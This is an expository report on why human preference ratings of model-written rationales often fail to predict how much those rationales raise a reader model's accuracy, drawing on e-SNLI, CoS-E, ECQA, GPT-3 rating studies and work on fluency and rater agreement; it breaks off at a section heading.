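# The gap between human preference ratings and task performance for model-generated rationales

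## What a rationale is and the two ways of scoring it

A rationale is a free-text explanation given for an answer. Language models write rationales alongside their answers, and people write them too, often for pay, to give researchers examples for training and testing models. Researchers score rationales in two ways. They can ask people how good the text is, or give it to a model and count how many more questions the model then gets right. The two scores often don't rise and fall together, though one would expect a good explanation to help whoever reads it.

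*Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) contains a typical example. The question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human-written rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." It supplies everyday knowledge that the question leaves out, without using the phrase "have fun". Older work on explanation mostly highlighted words in the input. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that highlighting falls short on questions like this one because the missing step is not in the input.

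In this report, the generator is the model that writes the rationale, and the reader model is the model that receives it and gives the answer. The same model can do both.

### The three datasets

Most early studies use the same three collections of human-written rationales. Researchers call these gold rationales and judge model-generated rationales against them.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to an existing corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the explanation reads "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Paid online workers saw the correct label,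 highlighted the words that mattered, and then wrote an explanation that had to make sense on its own. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of the explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62%. The rate was about twice that on entailment pairs, where the second sentence often repeats part of the first and leaves little to explain.

The hamburger question comes from CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), which Rajani and colleagues built on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Version 1.0 has three choices per question and version 1.11 has five. One worker explained each question, again knowing the right answer, and the software rejected explanations shorter than four words. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted all 1,221 rationales in the development set of version 1.11 and judged that 88% add no background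 knowledge. One reads, in full, "This word is most relevant".

ECQA re-annotates the CommonsenseQA questions with longer rationales that explain why the right choice is right and why each of the others is wrong. Sun and colleagues had raters compare ECQA with CoS-E on 120 questions, and the raters found useful background knowledge in 85.8% of the ECQA rationales and 30.0% of the CoS-E ones. So a "gold" rationale can be quite bad, and a model's rationale is not necessarily good because people prefer it to one from CoS-E.

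Two 2026 papers, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still use the e-SNLI and ECQA collections.

### Four ways to connect question, rationale and answer

The literature describes four main ways to arrange the question, rationale and answer. Whether researchers can measure a rationale's effect depends on which arrangement they use.

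| Arrangement | Order of events | Can a researcher swap the rationale and watch the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale only | question → rationale; then rationale → answer | Yes |
| Question plus rationale | question → rationale; then question + rationale → answer | Yes |
| Joint output | question → answer and rationale together | No |
| Reasoning trace | question → trace → answer, all in one model | Yes, if the researcher can write into the trace |

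In the rationale-only arrangement, the reader model is not given the question. It has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" given only that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time. This makes the answer depend on the rationale by construction, but it also changes the task. Camburu and colleagues give the example "A woman is a person", which correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Without the sentences, nobody could tell which relation the rationale is explaining. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the loss. With human-written rationales from CoS-E version 1.11, their reader model scored 68.63% when given the rationale alone and 80.84% when also given the question. On e-SNLI, where annotators were told to write self-contained text, the difference was about one point.

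Giving the reader both the question and the rationale avoids that problem, and most experiments on usefulness work this way. The researcher keeps the question fixed, varies the rationale, and records the answer. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) chose this setup in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* because it let them change the rationale before the reader answered. Changing the rationale can have a large effect. In a small test, Rajani and colleagues rewrote 50 rationales to be misleading, and accuracy on those questions fell from 60% to 30%. The same kind of model got 50% with no rationale.

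A model with joint output produces something like "Contradiction. The woman cannot be giving a sign and asleep at the same time." The answer comes out with the explanation or before it, so editing the explanation afterwards doesn't change the answer. Researchers can still compare a joint model with a different design, as Camburu and colleagues did. Their joint model labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, and they graded 34.68% of its explanations for those pairs as correct. A model that wrote the explanation first and then chose a label from the explanation alone scored 81.71% on labels and 64.27% on explanations. Better explanations went with lower accuracy, which looks like an early example of the gap. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the designs differ in much more than the quality of the text. In particular, the second model's classifier never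 sees the sentences.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the newest of the four. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer, as a person does when solving an arithmetic word problem. The same model writes and reads the trace, in the same run, but a researcher can still intervene by stopping the model partway, replacing what it has written, and letting it continue. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this to nine models at five points in the trace. The models usually recovered, even from inserted nonsense, but paraphrasing the trace lowered accuracy. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) uses the same method on three models, inserting hints into the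 trace to test whether the trace influences the answer.

A model might treat an altered trace differently if it can tell that someone has changed it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models and found detection only modestly above chance, even when they had replaced the whole trace with another model's and warned the model that a change was possible. They could not test the leading proprietary models, whose interfaces do not let outsiders write into the trace. This restriction also prevents outside researchers from swapping those models' traces for other purposes, so most of what they know about swapped traces comes from open models.

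### Preference ratings

A preference rating is a person's judgment of a rationale. It comes in several formats, and they are less interchangeable than they look.

In a head-to-head choice, the rater sees two rationales and picks one. Sun and colleagues asked raters to choose between a dataset rationale and a sentence that only combined the question and answer, or to answer "neither". For CoS-E, 92% of the verdicts were "neither". Without that option, the same 100 pairs would have produced a winner but not shown that both texts were poor.

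On a scale, raters score how good each rationale is by itself. Camburu and colleagues graded explanations from 0 to 1 with partial credit, so one with two of three required arguments scored two thirds. A checklist instead uses yes/no questions. Kunz and colleagues used one to check whether the text is a well-formed sentence, supports the label, is factually correct, gives a valid line of reasoning, and adds new information. A single preference would not show that a rationale met four of these criteria and failed the fifth. None of these criteria covers whether the text would help a person or model that did not already know the answer.

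### Accuracy change

The other score needs no raters. It is a subtraction:

accuracy change = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question alone

The term after the minus sign is the no-rationale baseline. Wiegreffe and colleagues use this formula with the dataset's correct answers as the key. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) gives the same difference in general form, as the reader's performance with the rationale minus its performance without it.

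Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, subtract in the same way but measure whether the reader can predict the answer given by the model that generated the rationale, whether or not that answer is correct. A rationale that argues persuasively for a wrong answer scores well on their measure and badly on accuracy change. Their measure suits someone who wants to understand a model, while accuracy change suits someone who wants correct answers. The baseline can vary too. Dhaini and colleagues attach rationales to the worked examples in a prompt, not to the question under test, so their baseline is a prompt with the same kind of examples and no explanations.

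Wiegreffe and colleagues used as readers copies of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

| Source of the rationale | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | +7.77 | +21.26 | +19.09 |
| Written by a model together with its answer | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| Written by a model trained without answers | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

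Human rationales helped performance a great deal, but generated ones hurt it. Explanation quality does not account for all of this difference. The human writers already knew the correct answer, while the generators had to work it out. The reader model had also been trained only on human rationales, so it would likely rely on any text in their place, even text that argued for the wrong choice.

A rationale written with knowledge of the answer can also leak the label, which means it gives the answer away without supplying any reason for it. For example, one CoS-E worker who was asked where to find a cheap book, with "discount store" among the choices, wrote "discount shop retail shop". A reader model will score well with that rationale, even though it contains no information about books. Sun and colleagues put 44.8% of the CoS-E rationales they sorted in this class. They contrast these with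 a rationale about why a basketball with a hole in it would not be full of air. It states that air cannot stay in an object with a hole, so the reader still has to take a step to reach the answer.

Hase and colleagues define leakage more broadly, as any case where a reader model can get the answer from the rationale alone. Under this definition, human explanations leak about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI. They do not regard this as a defect in itself. A sound reason often points to one answer. For example, "child does not imply daughter" gives a reason for the label "neutral" and also reveals it. Still, a large accuracy change is weak evidence of a good explanation until someone has checked for leakage, and measures that correct for it exist.

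### Plausible, faithful, useful

People who disagree about whether a rationale is "good" are often talking about different properties. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. They hold that human judgment of an explanation can measure only plausibility, since a person who could see whether the explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincingly an explanation supports the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

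Usefulness to a reader model is a third property, and neither of the others guarantees it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights go with the right answers, but the highlights misrepresent what the system did. Human-written rationales can also be useful without being faithful. The workers who wrote CoS-E were not describing how any model worked, so their text cannot be faithful to one, but it still raised a reader's accuracy by about 20 points.

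The rest of this report is about the gap between plausibility, which preference ratings measure, and usefulness, which changes in accuracy measure. It discusses faithfulness only where that helps explain the gap.

### Two forms of the gap

The disagreement can take two forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

In the no-advantage form, people prefer rationale A to rationale B, but the reader model does no better with A than with B, so ratings are a poor guide for choosing between rationales. In the below-baseline form, the rationale people prefer makes the reader model do worse than it does with no rationale.

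In 2019, Rajani and colleagues found something close to the below-baseline form. On the three-choice version of CommonsenseQA, generated rationales had raised their reader's accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on the development set. On the test set of the five-choice version, the reader scored 55.7% with generated rationales and 56.7% without. The researchers inspected the errors and reported no "obvious problems" with the explanations. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, the generator had written "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but the reader still failed to pick "dresser drawers". However, the drop was only one point, and the favourable opinion came from the researchers' own inspection, since nobody had rated these rationales against others.

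In a hypothetical complete test, a reader model answers 100 questions three times: with no rationale, with the rationale most raters prefer, and with the one they reject.

| Condition (invented numbers) | Right out of 100 | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 60 | |
| Preferred rationale | 58 | −2 |
| Rejected rationale | 64 | +4 |

Both forms of the gap are present. The preferred rationale has no advantage over the rejected one (58 right answers against 64), and it falls below the baseline of 60. Each form can also occur alone. If the preferred rationale had produced 62 right answers, it would have helped, but less than the rejected one, so only the no-advantage form would remain. If it had stayed at 58 and the rejected one had produced 55, raters would have picked the better of two rationales that both reduced performance, so only the below-baseline form would remain.

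Without a no-rationale condition, researchers would see the six-point difference but couldn't tell whether the preferred text helps or hurts. If they compared only the preferred text with no rationale, they would find the two-point loss but miss that a helpful alternative was available.

The totals also don't show how many answers changed in each direction. If the preferred rationale turned seven wrong answers into right ones and nine right answers into wrong ones, the net loss would be two. But with sixteen answers changing, chance alone would commonly move the total by about four, so 100 questions are too few to conclude that this rationale does harm. With 10,000 questions and the same proportions, the net loss would be 200 against a chance swing of about 40, which would be strong evidence of harm.

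## Rating studies: what people reward in an explanation

In a rating study, people judge explanations and no reader model sees them. The most detailed one on CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI dates from 2021, when Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, compared the paid workers' explanations with ones from GPT-3. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, and the version they used had no training in following instructions. (Wiegreffe also led the T5 experiments described earlier, which are separate work.)

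### GPT-3 against paid writers

The researchers randomly selected 250 CommonsenseQA questions and 250 e-SNLI sentence pairs. For each one, they gave GPT-3 between 8 and 24 worked examples, each with a question, its correct answer and an explanation, followed by the new question and its correct answer. GPT-3 then wrote an explanation for the answer it was given, as the paid writers had done.

Three raters judged each pair of explanations. They saw the question, the correct answer and both explanations, and picked the better one or called a tie. The researchers told raters to treat the answer as correct even if they disagreed with it, and to ignore minor grammar and spelling mistakes. The researchers showed the answer because in pilot studies they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported. But a rater who already knows the answer can't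 easily tell whether the explanation would have led anyone to it.

At first the worked examples came from the datasets, and GPT-3 copied their faults, including a misspelt phrase from CoS-E, "rivers flow trough valleys". The researchers then wrote their own explanations for the 115 example questions, and GPT-3's share of the votes rose on all three datasets. The bottom three rows of the table show results with a filter, described below. The last column is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

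| GPT-3 version | Paid writers from | Paid writer preferred (%) | Tie (%) | GPT-3 preferred (%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset examples | CoS-E | 20.3 | 34.9 | 44.8 | 0.5 |
| Dataset examples | ECQA | 52.7 | 12.9 | 34.4 | 0.2 |
| Dataset examples | e-SNLI | 63.6 | 11.6 | 24.8 | 0.3 |
| Researchers' examples | CoS-E | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 | 0.5 |
| Researchers' examples | ECQA | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 | 0.4 |
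| Researchers' examples | e-SNLI | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 | 0.2 |
| Researchers' examples + filter | CoS-E | 2.9 | 3.6 | 93.5 | 0.25 |
| Researchers' examples + filter | ECQA | 19.9 | 10.0 | 70.1 | 0.05 |
| Researchers' examples + filter | e-SNLI | 49.9 | 6.9 | 43.2 | 0.14 |

With the better examples and no filter, GPT-3 beat CoS-E easily, tied with ECQA and lost to e-SNLI. The win over CoS-E is weak evidence of quality because many CoS-E rationales are fragments. The tie with ECQA is more surprising because ECQA's writers usually supplied background knowledge.

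One CommonsenseQA question asks what results from applying for a job, and the correct choice is "being employed". The ECQA explanation begins "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in being employed". GPT-3 wrote "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." Two of the three raters preferred GPT-3's sentence. It reads better, but it restates the question with the answer filled in and adds a remark irrelevant to the choice. The ECQA explanation at least mentions the interview that comes between applying and being employed.

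### What goes with approval

Wiegreffe and colleagues also had raters score each explanation individually. Before seeing the question, raters judged whether the explanation was grammatical and true, with "need more information to judge" as an option. They then saw the question and answer, and judged whether the explanation added anything new and whether the new material supported the answer. In a separate run, raters judged whether the explanation was acceptable overall.

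The table shows how each attribute correlates with overall acceptability across 250 explanations from each of five sources (the three datasets and GPT-3 on each of the two tasks). It also gives GPT-3's and ECQA's average scores for the CommonsenseQA questions, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Attribute | Correlation with acceptability | GPT-3 average | ECQA average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
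| General (can be judged without the question) | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Supports the label | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Factual | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Adds new information | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Acceptable overall | | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Raters' approval is most strongly related to grammar and barely related to new information. Consistent with this, raters accepted ECQA's explanations less often than GPT-3's, even though they found that ECQA's contained much more new information and supported the answer somewhat better.

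There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The raters never saw the wrong choices, so the parts of ECQA's explanations that rule them out must have seemed irrelevant, and raters did tend to say that ECQA gave too much information. The correlations also pool very different sources. CoS-E had the worst average for grammar (−0.3) and by far the worst for acceptability (−0.9), so some of the 0.31 may just reflect CoS-E's poor quality overall.

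The 0.05 correlation may understate how much raters value new information, because they hardly agreed on what counts as new. Their agreement was 0.09 for GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, 0.00 for ECQA and slightly below zero for e-SNLI. If two people's answers to a question are unrelated to each other, they can't correlate well with anything else.

Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that no single attribute accounts for people's preferences and that those preferences are "not limited to surface-level features". The 0.22 for label support is some evidence for this, and the filter they built is better evidence.

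### A filter trained on approval

All three raters accepted GPT-3's explanation for only 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 31.5% of the e-SNLI pairs. These explanations came from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next word. GPT-3 then generated four more versions of each with some randomness. The extra versions were worse on average, but for 79.5% of the questions and 51.2% of the pairs, the set of five contained at least one that all three raters accepted, although it was difficult to pick out.

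The researchers collected about 19,000 yes-or-no acceptability judgments for each task and trained a smaller language model to predict them from the question, the correct answer and the explanation. They used this model as a filter that selected the explanation with the best predicted score for each item. On the CommonsenseQA test questions, the filter selected a unanimously accepted explanation 59.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for a random pick and 52.0% for the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability.

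The researchers also trained the filter on the explanation alone, without the question or answer. It then scored 47.3%, keeping more than half of its improvement over a random pick. Since the filter could still often predict whether people would accept an explanation, a good deal of their approval must depend on how the text reads by itself.

But the full filter also changed what the explanations contained. On the 156 CommonsenseQA questions where it replaced the greedy choice, the average score for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7 and the score for label support from 0.5 to 0.9, while the score for grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8. A filter trained on people's judgments would be unlikely to give up grammar for content if those judgments were about polish alone. This comparison is also cleaner than the correlations, because it compares explanations of the same question by the same model.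 It suggests that raters reward content when all the candidates are readable, and penalise bad English heavily when some are not.

### Easy text and hard text

The usual explanation for the appeal of well-written text is "processing fluency", a term from psychology for how easy something feels to take in. According to this account, people learn from experience that ease goes along with truth, so they treat ease as a sign of truth even when it has another cause.

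In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements were in colours that stood out well, such as blue, and others were in paler colours, such as yellow. The students judged a statement true more often when its colour stood out.

This result has not held up well. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, varied the colour contrast of written statements in two online experiments. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast made reading easier, but they were no more likely to judge them true. When Aktepe and Heck pooled their data with earlier studies, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

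The evidence on repetition is much stronger. People tend to believe a statement more if they have met it before. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect at 0.37 standard deviations across 182 studies with 31,184 participants, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. The effect persists when people know the relevant facts and when researchers pay them to be accurate. Fluency may not fully explain the effect. A rival theory holds that repetition links the ideas in a statement in memory, and that people judge whether the statement is true by how well those ideas cohere.

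None of these experiments used rationales, so applying their results here takes some guesswork. A rationale that restates the question and answer repeats what the rater has just read, which could make it feel true. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, the repetition effect appears reliably only when people see easy and hard statements together. If this also holds for explanations, head-to-head choices should favour the smoother text more than separate scores do.

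Ease of reading can't fully explain the ratings, because raters sometimes prefer text that is harder to read. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why a film recommender had picked a film for a user. They varied what the model knew about the user and the system, and 216 people and 14 LLM judges scored the explanations on statements such as "I am satisfied with the explanation."

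| Property of the explanation | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with LLM judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 0.458 | 0.506 |
| Ease of reading (Flesch score) | −0.307 | −0.533 |

In Wardatzky and colleagues' human study, longer explanations got higher ratings, and so did explanations that were harder to read. The prompt with the lowest-rated explanations also produced the shortest ones, at about 28 words each. But the study compared only five ways of prompting the model, so length and difficulty are mixed up with other differences between the prompts.

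Some of the confusion comes from the word "fluent", which language-model researchers use for text that is grammatical and natural. A long sentence full of technical terms can be fluent in this sense and still be hard to read. The rating studies show that people like fluent text, but the studies give much less support to the idea that people like whatever is easiest to process.

The order of the ratings in the film study is also worrying. People gave the highest average score, 3.63 out of 5, to explanations from a prompt that contained neither the user's viewing history nor the recommender's reasons. The model had made up a history or a taste for some genre. They gave the lowest, 3.12, to the only explanations in the human study written from the path the recommender had followed to reach the film. The participants were judging recommendations meant for somebody else and might have noticed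 an invented history more easily if it had been their own.

### Assertive text

Confidence also affects ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. The texts were not rationales, but the raters' task was much the same. One group scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and errors in restating the prompt lowered it much less. Raters also preferred the models' texts to the human-written references, so GPT-3's success against CoS-E was not an isolated result.

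In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told the models to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously and as if unfamiliar with the topic. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The paid raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary output, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false.

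Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. People may reward confidence, or better answers may come across as more confident. The error counts are more convincing because the researchers could compare them with a separate estimate of the truth, although they made that estimate themselves and knew what they were testing for.

Using a checklist with a separate question about facts may not prevent such effects. To test this, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the text irrelevant but no less true, and raters were told to judge facts in absolute terms, yet they marked these texts as less factual. They seem to have formed an overall opinion first and let it influence their answers to the individual questions. The same could happen with the checklists that researchers use for rationales.

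### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1978 experiment, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had people ask to go first at a photocopier. Some gave a real reason, and others gave an empty or "placebic" one, saying that they had to make copies. The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small, but not when it was large. Langer and her colleagues proposed that people attend to the content of a justification only when something prompts them to.

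Later work found that people like other additions that explain nothing. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists several, including extra length and a technical label for the thing being explained. The most famous is irrelevant neuroscience. Weisberg and colleagues gave people sound and circular explanations of psychological findings, and added a sentence about the brain to half of them. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people generally chose the sound explanation over the circular one, except when only the circular one mentioned the brain. In a follow-up, experts judged that the added sentences made the sound explanations worse, while non-experts rated explanations higher when they included those sentences.

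Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that attempts to replicate the effect of irrelevant neuroscience text on ratings, and a similar effect for brain images, had largely failed. In their own experiments, people found neuroscience persuasive when it supported what they already believed and faulted the same study when it did not. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce the brain-image result. The follow-up by Weisberg's group is evidence that irrelevant text can raise ratings, but the effect is probably less general than its fame suggests.

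Two recent experiments come closer to the case of model-written rationales. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start drawing their Social Security pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. A third of the participants got only that, and another third also got an empty explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The rest got a useful one, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then did ten new cases without help.

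| Group | Average error on new cases (years) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Empty explanation | 3.05 |
| Useful explanation | 2.52 |

The people who read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who read empty ones. But the two groups' satisfaction with the system that gave explanations differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale, so satisfaction ratings alone would have given no reason to prefer the useful explanations.

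Shymanski and colleagues predicted that people would be more satisfied with any explanation than with none, but the group given empty explanations was no more satisfied with the practice session than the group given none. People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice session and to how well the explanations helped them understand, with correlations of about 0.39 and 0.32. The ratings apparently depended more on how well people thought they were doing than on which explanations they had read.

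*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier version with chess puzzles. The empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", and the useful one named the tactic, as in "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The useful explanations led to better scores on new puzzles, but satisfaction did not differ significantly. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in satisfaction.

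The empty explanations in both experiments restate what the reader has just learned, whereas the placebo rationales that researchers give to models are taken from a different item.

People can read an explanation, learn nothing, and not notice. Psychologists call a related mistake the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the tendency to think one understands how something works until one has to explain it. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Chromik and others in which people read explanations of an AI system's decisions and rated their own understanding. Their ratings dropped after they were tested on what they had understood. Most rating studies don't include such a test, so people rate explanations while still under the illusion.

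### How far raters agree

Raters often disagree about which explanations are good. In the comparisons of GPT-3 with paid writers, agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.5. In the film study, it was between 0.043 and 0.111 among people who saw explanations from the same prompt. Wardatzky and colleagues cite 0.67 as the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. They also checked whether they had happened to pick ambiguous explanations and found that they had not, since people disagreed almost as much about explanations on which the LLM judges gave similar scores.

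Hosking and colleagues report much higher agreement, from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals. But they used a different statistic, which tends to be higher when one answer is much more common than the other. They also asked whether a specific error, such as a refusal, was present, and people agree on that more easily than on whether an explanation is good.

Low agreement doesn't make the averages worthless. Each row of the GPT-3 table rests on 750 verdicts, and a result of 78.9% to 7.2% is not an accident. It matters more when researchers want to know whether a particular explanation is good. A standard formula, named after Spearman and Brown, estimates how reliable the average of *k* raters is when the agreement between single raters is *r*:

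reliability = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With three raters and an agreement of 0.3, which is typical of these studies, the reliability is about 0.56. Reaching 0.9 would take 21 raters per explanation. (The calculation is rough because Krippendorff's alpha is not exactly the *r* in the formula.) The film study had about 17 raters per explanation, but their agreement was near 0.07, so the reliability was still only about 0.56. Such ratings can show which of two methods people prefer on average, but they are much less dependable for sorting individual explanations into good and bad. Researchers need that sorting to check whether the good ones help a reader model more.

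Adding more raters would not make approval a measure of accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 CommonsenseQA questions with the correct answers and had it write explanations. When GPT-3 had to answer the same questions without being told the answers, it got 50.8% right. Raters found its explanations equally acceptable whether or not it could answer the question itself.

The ratings also don't measure whether an explanation would help a reader model. In the job example, both texts contain the words "being employed", so a reader model could probably find the right choice with either one, and perhaps without any explanation. Knowing that two of three people preferred GPT-3's sentence doesn't help predict whether the model would need an explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues did not give the explanations to a reader model, so their effect on its accuracy is unknown.

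## Experiments that both rate a rationale and give it to a classifier

To test whether human ratings predict usefulness, researchers must have people rate rationales and also give rationales from the same source to a reader model. Kunz and colleagues did both in 2022. On one of their two datasets, raters clearly preferred one generator's rationales to another's, but the reader model did equally well with either. Other studies from the same period found that ratings and usefulness agreed. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the reader models differed in their training and in how well they could answer without rationales.

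### Two generators and six readers

Kunz and colleagues built both generators from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The explanation-only generator learned only to write explanations, while the joint generator also learned to predict the label.

For ECQA, the researchers paired each question with each of its five answer choices. A generator wrote an explanation for each pair, and its input did not show whether the choice was right. The reader model was BERT, a small language model that classifies text. It used the question, the choice and the explanation to label the choice "justify" or "refute". Its answer to the question was the choice with the highest "justify" score.

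The researchers trained six readers for each dataset. The table shows how each one did, in percent (macro-F1 is a second score, explained below).

| Rationales in training | Rationales in the test | ECQA accuracy | ECQA macro-F1 | e-SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 33.8 | 37.8 | 89.8 |
| Gold | Gold | 94.5 | 90.6 | 99.3 |
| Gold | Explanation-only | 25.3 | 51.4 | 84.4 |
| Gold | Joint | 23.1 | 48.9 | 84.3 |
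| Gold, then explanation-only | Explanation-only | 46.0 | 63.1 | 86.6 |
| Gold, then joint | Joint | 46.8 | 63.4 | 86.3 |

For the ratings, they picked 200 random items from each dataset. Three of the authors answered five yes/no questions about each item's gold rationale and its two generated ones. They judged grammar and truth from the rationale alone, then looked at the label, and only then at the rest of the item. These are the shares of "yes" answers for ECQA, in percent:

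| Question | Gold | Explanation-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed sentence? | 60.3 | 57.3 | 60.7 |
| Supports the label? | 68.2 | 51.3 | 32.0 |
| Factually correct? | 59.3 | 44.3 | 33.3 |
| Valid line of reasoning? | 49.0 | 28.5 | 10.7 |
| Adds new information? | 17.3 | 12.6 | 21.1 |

### Different ratings, equal accuracy

The raters found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the explanation-only generator's rationales and 10.7% of the joint generator's. The two sets were about equally grammatical, so grammar can't explain the preference. The explanation-only rationales also scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity to the gold rationales (0.31 versus 0.25).

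The reader's accuracy was nearly the same with both generators. After further training on each generator's text, it answered 46.0% of the questions correctly with the explanation-only rationales and 46.8% with the joint generator's. The 0.8-point difference is within the range of chance, which would move each figure by about a point even with 2,000 test questions. If the reader had needed valid reasoning, the nearly threefold difference in validity should have produced a larger difference in accuracy. Both results are well above the 33.8% baseline, so this experiment does not show the form of the gap in which accuracy falls below the baseline.

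The ratings matched the reader's performance in one comparison. Raters gave the gold rationales the highest scores for support, truth and validity, and the reader did by far the best with them. This is partly because ECQA's writers knew which choice was right, and some of their rationales merely state whether a choice is right, such as "Poverty is not an appropriate option." A reader can copy the verdict from that sentence without any reasoning.

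Kunz and colleagues also compared only the averages of two generators. They do not report whether the reader did better on items whose rationales the raters had found valid. The averages could be equal even if validity helped on individual items, if something else about the joint generator's text made up for its lower validity.

### Training on gold text and testing on generated text

The readers trained only on gold rationales did very badly with generated ones, scoring 25.3% and 23.1% on ECQA, where guessing would give 20%. The likely reason, as with the T5 readers described earlier, is that they had learned to follow the rationale, because gold rationales always support the correct answer.

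Further training on generated text raised the reader's accuracy by more than 20 points. The rationales in that training were often wrong, so the reader could learn to discount some of them. To check whether the unfamiliar style of the generated text had been the real problem, Kunz and colleagues trained two readers on generated rationales alone and tested them on gold ones. These readers scored 52.2% and 47.9% on the gold rationales, compared with 40.6% and 46.9% on generated ones, so the change of style evidently did them little harm.

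This mismatch is also relevant to an apparent contradiction with Rajani and colleagues, who used a similar pipeline in 2019 and found that generated explanations helped. Kunz and colleagues describe that earlier reader as trained on gold explanations and tested on generated ones. They guess that it succeeded either because Rajani's group tuned their model better or because the poor quality of CoS-E prepared the reader for bad text. But Rajani and colleagues both trained and tested their most successful reader on generated explanations. It therefore had no mismatch, like the readers in the last two rows of the table, which also beat their baseline.

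The other reason for the 2019 success was an easier test, with three choices per question. The gain disappeared with five choices. Rajani and colleagues also used their generator on two other datasets without retraining it, and accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on one and from 89.8% to 89.5% on the other.

### Why macro-F1 rose while accuracy fell

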